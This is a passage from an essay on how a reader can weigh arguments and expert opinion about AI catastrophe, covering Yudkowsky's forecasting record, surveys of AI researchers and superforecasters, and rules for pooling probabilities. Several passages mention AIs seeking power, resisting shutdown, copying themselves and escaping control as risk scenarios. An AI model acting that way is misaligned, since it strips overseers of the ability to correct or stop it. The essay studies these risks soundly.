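The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people who are competent in one field judge questions in another, where they lack the evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers are easy to believe because they are experts in something, and they may not notice that they have left their own field. Even scientists who study a subject may not be experts on every question about it. Friedman and Huemer agreed, for instance, that climate scientists aren't experts on how climate change will affect people, because that depends on how people respond.

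No single field covers AI catastrophe. Points 2, 4 and 16 of "AGI Ruin" alone require knowledge of biochemistry, politics and machine learning. Yudkowsky is outside his expertise when he writes about the biochemistry, and so is a machine learning professor who says that governments will obviously step in before anything terrible happens.

Goldman separates the main questions in a field from questions about the existing evidence and arguments. Someone who knows the arguments thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense, even if they are wrong about the main questions. People who have studied AI risk for years are experts in this sense. Nobody can yet show that they are experts in the strong sense, which requires being right, because nobody knows whether catastrophe is coming.

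The reader should trust specialists most on their own part of the argument and much less on the total. She shouldn't ignore people for giving an overall estimate, because somebody has to combine the parts, and whoever does will have to judge some points outside their expertise.

### Yudkowsky's track record

In June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" appeared, the AI governance researcher Garfinkel (2022) used track records to argue in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and that Yudkowsky wasn't asking people to defer. But he thought people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk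 of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

Garfinkel gave six examples. He called the first two fairly clear-cut:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and argued that by default it would lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010.

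Garfinkel's next three complaints are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, which both turned out to be central to AI progress, though he also praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too much on a theorem about rational choice to predict how AIs would behave. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

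Garfinkel said in the post that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, he said he should have explained that he chose the examples that came to mind after he had already formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. He also said he hadn't done enough to support his main claim, about how much people should defer, and would either defend it properly or drop it. He said he might remove the example about rational choice because commenters had shown him a more favourable way to read it. He stood by the claim that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He argued that the nanotechnology example wasn't like a silly school essay because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years acting on the belief.

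Ngo replied that Garfinkel was using the wrong method, because people who break new ground make big claims and get some wrong, while most others avoid such failures by never making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, because deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and exact credences matter less. As evidence, he pointed out that the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

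Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities. He later added that people can be early to an idea because they are too confident and believe it before there is enough evidence.

Cherry-picked failures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than failures found at random. Suppose Yudkowsky's very confident predictions come true either 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. A failure is 8 times as likely at the lower rate, so if a reader picked two predictions at random and both had failed, the likelihood ratio for overconfidence would be 8 × 8, or 64. But Garfinkel went looking for failures. If Yudkowsky had made 20 such predictions, the chance of finding at least two failures would be 26% at the higher rate and almost 100% at the lower one, a ratio of only about 4. That is still decent evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't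 measure how often Yudkowsky is wrong or show that anybody else would do better.

Ngo's evidence has a weakness that Goldman would recognise. Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to create the community that moved towards his views, so many of its members may just be repeating him. People with other views may also have stayed away. A commenter on the LessWrong link to Garfinkel's post suggested that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky generally don't bother to engage with him. Christiano's 19 agreements with "AGI Ruin" are better evidence, because he examined the list critically and rejected much of it.

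The two were also answering different questions. Ngo was mostly thinking about how to act on several conflicting views at once. He recommends working out what each view implies you should do, and giving each one some influence over the decisions that matter most according to that view. Averaging the views' probabilities question by question can make the result too high as well as too low. In an example based on his, one adviser thinks you have a 90% chance of getting into a university and a 10% chance of being glad you went if you get in, while another thinks the reverse. Each adviser's estimates imply a 9% chance that you will get in and be glad, but averaging them first gives 50% for each question, and multiplying those averages gives 25%.

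But the exact credences matter to the reader, who wants to know how likely catastrophe is. Rohin Shah argued in the same discussion that they can also matter for decisions. Work on preventing extinction from other causes makes a lasting difference only if AI doesn't kill everyone, so someone who puts that risk at 5% should consider the work 19 times as valuable as someone who puts it at 95%.

So she can reasonably use Yudkowsky as a guide to which dangers deserve attention, and look elsewhere for how likely they are. If she does use his probability estimate, she should first make it somewhat less extreme.

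### A procedure for one point

Suppose the conclusion of the made-up list depends on a point about how training shapes an AI's goals, and the reader can't judge that point herself. Based on the author's record on the points she did check, she gives it a 70% chance of being true, or odds of 7:3.

A reader should first narrow the question until a single field could answer it. For example, she could narrow "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" to "Do AIs keep pursuing what developers trained them to pursue when circumstances change?", which is a question for machine learning researchers.

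Then she should look for people whose predictions about that question have already come true or failed. She should collect their dull predictions as well as the dramatic ones, and decide what counts as a failure before she checks them. Someone with a mediocre record on this question is more useful to her than someone with a brilliant record on a different one.

A reader deciding whom to trust should ask how each person came to their view, and whether they can defend it without repeating someone else. She should also ask who pays them, why they entered the field, and what they have said in public that would be embarrassing to take back. Most people who choose to work on AI risk already found the arguments convincing, as Garfinkel noted, so their average estimate of the risk may be too high.

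Say the reader finds four researchers who have studied the question, and three of them agree with the list's author. One of the three reached that view through her own experiments, and the other two learned it from her and can't add anything when pressed. The reader gives the experimenter a likelihood ratio of 2 and the two followers a ratio of 1. The fourth researcher disagrees and has a better record of predicting experimental results, so the reader gives that disagreement a ratio of 1/3. The reader's credence in the point started at 70%, or odds of 7:3. Multiplying those odds by 2 and by 1/3 gives 14:9, so the credence falls to 61%. If the reader had counted all three supporters as separate experts with a ratio of 2 each, it would have risen to 86%.

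## What AI experts and forecasters say, and how well they have forecast

A reader who has asked a few specialists about single points can also consult surveys of what large groups think of the conclusion. AI researchers, safety specialists, superforecasters and the public have given very different answers. Some of the difference is real disagreement, but some comes from how the questions were worded and who ended up in each group.

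### Machine-learning researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. For one question, 1,321 of them estimated how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

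The median answers in AI Impacts' surveys have hardly changed. According to its *FAQ* on its methods, every median in the first three rounds was 5% or 10%. In 2023, the median was 5% when the question covered AI catastrophes of every kind and 10% when it covered only those caused by people's inability to control AI, though the narrower group can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows that a change of wording can double the median answer.

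The wording of a question can apparently change estimates of extinction risk a great deal. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that people who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

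Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited replied, and frightened researchers may have been keener to do so. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence against such a bias is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

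Some of the AI researchers surveyed couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, so their answers are first impressions. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers as a group don't find catastrophe absurd, but poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

A separate team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, and few mentioned extinction, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Researchers' views on policy may have changed more than their median estimates. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development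 of the most advanced AI.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from much the same text, which probably included news of the surveys, so their answers aren't independent and their agreement adds very little evidence.

### Safety specialists, forecasters and the public

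In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The 25% isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because the question covered every cause, not just AI, and included disempowerment, which people interpreted differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that such a future might not be bad.

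The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts take it fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 round, which included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts answered it separately for a slow world, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

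| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some panelists thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

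That last figure is hard to square with opinion polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Anything that destroyed humanity would also kill at least 50 people. The samples differ and the poll set no deadline, and respondents also probably didn't mean by "somewhat likely" what a forecaster would. The poll shows that many people are uneasy, but it shouldn't be treated as a probability estimate. The unease is fairly moderate in practice, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

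### Whether knowledge makes people more worried

One explanation for the gap between safety specialists and other AI researchers is that the specialists know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 people, mostly academics who publish on machine learning, how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

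Many respondents didn't know the terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with almost any goal would pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. (The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it doesn't match the results.) 58% knew at most the name of "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves.

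Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the connection was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. About half of respondents (51%) expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation. Many must therefore have held much the same idea as instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

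Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the same correlation would appear if people who are already worried go and read about the subject. The sample makes this second explanation more plausible, because most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, which people presumably join because they are worried. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought we can always turn AIs off. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 17, or 24%, agreed with that claim. This would still be lower than the 41% who agreed among the rest of the sample, though the gap would be smaller.

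Field also ran an experiment, which can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Respondents were randomly given one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, since only 87 people reached this part of the survey and five minutes of reading can't make anyone an expert. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by people who hadn't. Knowledge may raise concern a little, but it is unlikely to explain why one group says 5% and another 25%.

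### A tournament and an attempt to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether superforecasters and specialists would agree more after arguing with each other. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that between June and October 2022, 169 of them took part in a tournament that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They forecast alone at first, then in teams that mixed the two groups. At the end, the median superforecaster still gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%.

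People who were more worried complained that the superforecasters hadn't spent enough time on AI or met the right experts. So in 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for several weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, chosen because they thought the risk was low.

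The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Evidence with a ratio of 10, which would be very strong for this subject, would raise the sceptic's probability only to about 1.2%.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best of these "cruxes" was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even one of the top cruxes was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

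Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive by 2100. They differed more in their general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted extraordinary evidence for an unprecedented event, while the worried group thought that building something more capable than ourselves was reason enough to expect trouble. Their forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI, with a median of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

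One superforecaster from the 2022 tournament argued that the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was a bad sign for the case for catastrophe. On this view, if careful people with good records spend many hours on a long argument and remain unconvinced, the argument probably isn't strong enough to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. Others replied that the institute had picked these people for disagreeing, and that their records came from geopolitical questions settled within months. The superforecaster answered that the 2022 group hadn't been picked for scepticism and hadn't changed their minds either. That is a fair reply to the complaint about selection, but it doesn't address the one about records. The superforecaster's reasoning also counts against the sceptics' own arguments, which failed to convince the specialists.

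### What individuals said in late 2026

Christiano, whose objections to "AGI Ruin" are discussed above, has become more worried. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles says his statement spread worldwide.

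Christiano's statement deserves more attention than most because he was one of the best-informed critics of the pessimists, so readers wouldn't have expected it from him. But he gave no number, and "meaningful" could mean 5% or 50%. The statement also doesn't show that his earlier objections were wrong, since someone can think that Yudkowsky's point 13 fails and still become alarmed by how fast AI is improving.

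Some prominent sceptics remain. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate their view that AI should be understood in the same way as earlier powerful technologies, though they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says flatly that humanity's death isn't coming. For the extremes among AI researchers, Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who has put it below 1%. Because a reader can find a famous expert to support almost any number, she should decide whom to ask before she knows what they say.

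### How good their forecasts have been

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. It found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Superforecasters and specialists also both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four tests of AI ability, and specialists had given 24.6%.

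So the specialists gave the true outcome about 2.5 times as much probability. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 40 to 1. But the same fast progress caused all four, and someone who underestimated it once would underestimate it every time. The right ratio is therefore much closer to 2.5 than to 40.

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

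Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

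Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was fairly close on most tests. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but on Cybench, which measures hacking ability, the median was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, which is easier than predicting further out.

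Todd's review covers one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always predicts rapid change will look better than anyone who always bets on the status quo. A slow period would reverse this. Still, superforecasters' expectations about AI progress have been too low since 2022, so they should no longer be treated as the neutral starting point.

### Why a good record on progress is only partial evidence

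A forecast of catastrophe depends on how soon AI becomes very powerful and on what happens then. Benchmark results test only the first part.

The panel's medians show how much this matters. Take a forecaster who accepts them, with a 2% risk by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her total is:

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

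Suppose she then learns that AI is progressing much faster than she expected, and raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 80%. Her total probability of catastrophe rises to 8.4%. Superforecasters who have been wrong about progress ought to make a similarly large change. But even if she became certain of rapid progress, her total couldn't go above 10%. Somebody else with an identical record of forecasting AI benchmarks might put the risk in a rapid world at 50%.

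This problem arose in the adversarial collaboration. Its two sides agreed that powerful AI would very probably arrive this century, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. The reader can't judge from FrontierMath scores or revenue figures which side was right about catastrophe.

Forecasts about the steps in between would help more, and the panel has made several. Its experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This bears on whether governments would act in time, as optimists assume and Yudkowsky doubts. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models had already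 been released. The panel also gave a 25% chance of a major harm event by 2031. If one happens, governments' response to it would be better evidence than any benchmark.

### Who joins each group, and what they stand to lose

People don't choose between AI safety and building AI at random, and this selection alone could produce a large gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk, even if nobody learned anything about it from their work. Suppose that one in ten technically able people thinks the risk is 50% and the rest think it is 3%, so that the average is 7.7%. If the worried people are ten times as likely as the rest to go into AI safety, the average among safety specialists will be about 28%. If they are a third as likely as the rest to take a job building AI, the average among the builders will be just under 5%.

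Real groups show the same effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their average answer before anyone had spoken was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference from AI researchers' answers partly to who chose to attend. Critics of the February 2026 survey similarly complained that the summit's organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. People who think AGI is far away but worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists, so they seldom appear in surveys of safety specialists.

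Superforecasters qualify by forecasting accurately, mostly on geopolitics, whatever their views on AI. This makes them less biased about whether AI is dangerous. But in geopolitics, expecting things to stay roughly the same is usually right, and that habit may explain why they keep underestimating AI.

Money and reputation may also affect what experts say. Messer says that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote, however, that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible, in a thread quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon had heard the private conversations and gave up a job to say so, which gives the claim some weight, although people who resign over a danger are not a random sample of those who heard such conversations. In *Pacing the Frontier*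 (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

It would also be awkward for sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor to change their minds. They call their essay "AI as Normal Technology" the most influential thing either of them has done. They have renamed their newsletter after it and are turning it into a book.

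Nobody knows how much these pressures bias the answers, but readers often know in which direction, and can give extra weight to answers that go against it. For example, half of the AI researchers, whose careers depend on AI, put the risk at 5% or more, and a quarter of the safety specialists, whose work matters most if the danger is great, put it at 14% or less.

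## Combining the parts into one credence

The reader now has to combine the points she checked, her estimate of how reliable the rest are, and what a few experts told her into one credence. When an argument needs several claims to all be true, she multiplies their probabilities. When several separate arguments support the same conclusion, she adds up the evidence from each.

### Adding up separate arguments

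Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are often easier to work with because they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds one bit.

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% credence in catastrophe, or odds of 1:19 (−4.25 bits). She then reads ten arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.585 bits). If the arguments are independent, they add 5.85 bits and raise her odds to about 3:1, a credence of about 75%, even though none of them is strong.

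If the ten arguments overlap so much that they count as only three independent ones, her credence rises to just 15%. If they count as five, it rises to 29%. So she has to decide how many independent arguments there are before she combines them.

The exact method is to judge each argument as if she already accepted the earlier ones. An argument that AIs would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, might have a ratio of 1.5. An argument that they would resist being switched off might also have a ratio of 1.5 if she met it first. But anyone who accepts that AIs would seek power already expects them to resist being switched off, so after the first argument the second might have a ratio of only 1.05. A rougher method is to group the arguments that a single fact would defeat and count each group as roughly one argument.

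Overlap also matters when the arguments describe different routes to catastrophe. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a formula for two arguments that share a premise and are otherwise independent:

P(at least one holds) = P(first) + P(second) − P(first) × P(second) ÷ P(shared premise)

Say both routes need an AI that seeks power, which she thinks 40% likely, and each also needs something else that is 50% likely. Each route then has a 20% chance, and the chance of at least one is 30%. If she had treated the routes as independent, she would have got 36%. With three or more routes, she has to go back to the tree instead of combining two into one number and then adding the third, because the combined number doesn't show which premises the routes share.

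Some readers discount overlapping arguments much more heavily. Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, ignores long lists such as "AGI Ruin" because anyone could write an equally long list for the other side. He thinks most of the shorter arguments rephrase one idea, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so he counts them together as one bit of evidence. He starts from a prediction market's 13% and says this takes him to 30%. The correct figure is 23%, because one bit doubles the odds from 0.15 to 0.30. He seems to have read the new odds as a probability.

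Counting the rephrased arguments once is sensible, but ignoring the list is harder to defend. Somebody could also write 100 reasons for optimism, but they might be much worse than the 100 for pessimism, and she can find out only by checking some of each. Zoellner also says that longer arguments are weaker because more details have to be true. As one commenter answered, many details only clarify an argument, so its conclusion doesn't depend on them.

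People may also judge a case by the average strength of its arguments, rather than by adding or multiplying them. This idea is the subject of *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, an online discussion prompted by AI risk. One commenter thought people go by the weakest argument, or by the strongest if they like the speaker. Any of these habits would mislead a reader. If she has an argument with a likelihood ratio of 5 and finds an independent one with a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio rises to 6, although the average falls.

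### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked at GiveWell, used to look for one fairly strong argument for or against giving money to reduce AI risk. His views kept changing, often by a lot, because each new piece of evidence could make him rethink the whole argument. He noticed that the people whose views on such questions held up better than his relied on many weak, largely independent arguments, and he decided to do the same.

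His example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises earnings. He gives six weak arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more and that employers see the subjects as a sign of intelligence, and lists objections to each. If the objections to each argument have a 50% chance of defeating it, and are independent, the chance that they defeat all six is less than 2%. Some of the objections overlap, so he settles on about 90% for the claim.

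That calculation gives the chance that at least one argument survives, and one surviving weak argument doesn't prove much. Adding log-odds is a better way to reach a similar answer. Six independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each take even odds to 92%. If the six overlap so much that they count as only three independent arguments, they take even odds to 77%.

Sinick accepts that the main weakness of relying on many weak arguments is that they may not be independent. He imagines an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, impressive people are joining it, and the business looks good on its merits. A bubble would explain all four. Critics added that weak arguments are easy to invent for whichever side you favour, and that listing them hides the structure of the case. Sinick recommends using both methods, with weak arguments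 from both sides, and thinks four to eight weak arguments are enough.

For a list like the made-up one, the first step is to work out which claims the conclusion needs. If it needs four and the fourth is false, 36 weak reasons for the other three can't make up for that. The weak arguments help set the probability of each of the four claims.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky draws a related distinction in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, you break a question into parts, make your best guess at each and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you consider what several perspectives imply about the question and limit the influence of any perspective you are unsure of, however extreme its conclusion.

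Multiplying the probabilities in a tree is sequence thinking. A cluster thinker would treat the result as one perspective among several. Other perspectives might be that most past predictions of the end of the world were wrong, or that AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

Karnofsky argues that a single bad number can make sequence thinking go badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson once defended cryonics with ten propositions, each 50% to 80% likely. If the true probability of one of them were 1 in 100,000, the case would fail. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height, who shouldn't jump no matter what the argument promises. But he thinks sequence thinking is better for discovering new ideas and explaining them. He uses it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

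Several commenters objected to the limit on influence. Robert Wiblin imagined a charity that promotes space travel, and said a cluster thinker might not change its ranking at all if astronomers found that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone had thought. Karnofsky replied that even an ideal reasoner might not react to that news. Nick Beckstead pointed out that a few arguments that an act would be rude or odd shouldn't outweigh one uncertain argument that it could cause a nuclear meltdown.

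These objections are about how much is at stake, which affects what the reader should do but not how likely catastrophe is. She can therefore limit a shaky argument's influence on her credence and still fully consider the size of the disaster when she acts. Karnofsky says he defends cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, and that it often leaves a person without a settled belief about anything other than the decision.

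Helen Toner worried that when someone loses one argument and immediately offers another, it can be hard to tell whether they are weighing many perspectives or rationalising. The same worry applies to credences. Beckstead suggested that a cluster thinker should re-examine the other arguments whenever one is seriously weakened. The reader does this automatically if she lowers her estimate of the author's reliability each time a point fails.

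Owen Cotton-Barratt added that when two methods give very different answers, you should go back and look for a mistake before you combine them.

### Finishing the example

The reader checked two of the made-up list's four load-bearing points, and both were among the six points that held. She isn't certain that she judged them correctly, so she gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second, supposing the first is true, 0.6. The author's record on the eight checked points gives a 0.51 chance that the two unchecked ones both hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is:

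0.8 × 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.24

She thinks there would still be a 2% risk of catastrophe if the argument failed. Her own-view credence is therefore:

0.24 + (0.76 × 0.02) = 0.26

This leaves out what the four researchers told her about how training shapes an AI's goals.

Six of the eight points held. If only four had, the same calculation would give 15%, and if all eight had, it would give 40%. It couldn't give more than 48% however well the author did, because the reader gives the two points she checked herself a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.6.

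Her other guesses affect the result about as much. If the points the argument depends on are harder to get right, and each unchecked one has only an independent 50% chance of being correct, she gets 14%. If the risk without the argument is 10% instead of 2%, she gets 32%. She could fairly describe her view as "about a quarter, and quite possibly half or one and a half times that".

### Combining her view with the experts'

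Suppose the experts she trusts put the risk at 5%, which was also the median answer in the largest survey of AI researchers. The simplest way to combine this with her 26% is to average the two, which gives just over 15%. Another common way is to average the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did. Her odds are 0.351 and theirs are 0.0526, so the combined probability is 12%.

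Tammet and colleagues show that no single rule for combining two credences is always correct, because the right rule depends on where the credences came from. Averaging the probabilities is right if one of two alternatives applies and you don't know which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. Multiplying the odds is right if two people started with the same credence and then saw independent evidence, but you have to divide by their starting odds once because both people's odds include them. Averaging the log-odds is right if, for example, both people saw independent evidence and each reported log-odds twice as large as their evidence justified.

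The choice can make an enormous difference to her result:

| How she combines 26% and 5% | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 15% |
| Average the log-odds | 12% |
| Multiply the odds, if everyone started at 50% | 1.8% |
| Multiply the odds, if everyone started at 2% | 48% |

The last result is higher than both 26% and 5% because someone who began at 2% must have found evidence for catastrophe to reach either number. If everyone had started at 5%, the experts would have learned nothing that changed their minds, and the result would be her own 26%.

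Specialists disagree about the best default way to combine probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, if exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two, averaging log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome a third.

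A commenter replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people say a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter answered that sometimes the tenth person has looked something up and the other nine are guessing. According to one participant in the discussion, averaging log-odds has clearly beaten averaging probabilities on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Support for geometric pooling* reports a proof that, when people share a starting credence, a weighted average of their probabilities can't in general match what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from them.

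The reader's situation is closest to the "Cambridge" case. She and the experts have looked at much the same arguments and reached different answers, so she is mostly unsure whose reading is right. Averaging probabilities suits that kind of uncertainty, and the difference between 15% and 12% is small compared with her other uncertainties.

The choice of averaging rule matters much more when one of the numbers is extreme. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was 0.12%. Averaging that with her 26% gives 13% using probabilities and 2% using log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging log-odds gives weight to how low an expert's probability is, whereas averaging probabilities largely ignores it. Whether she should move that far towards the sceptics depends on whether they have evidence that could justify so much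 confidence. A lottery's rules can justify a probability of 1 in 100 million, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI, so she has good reason to prefer averaging probabilities here.

### Choosing the weights

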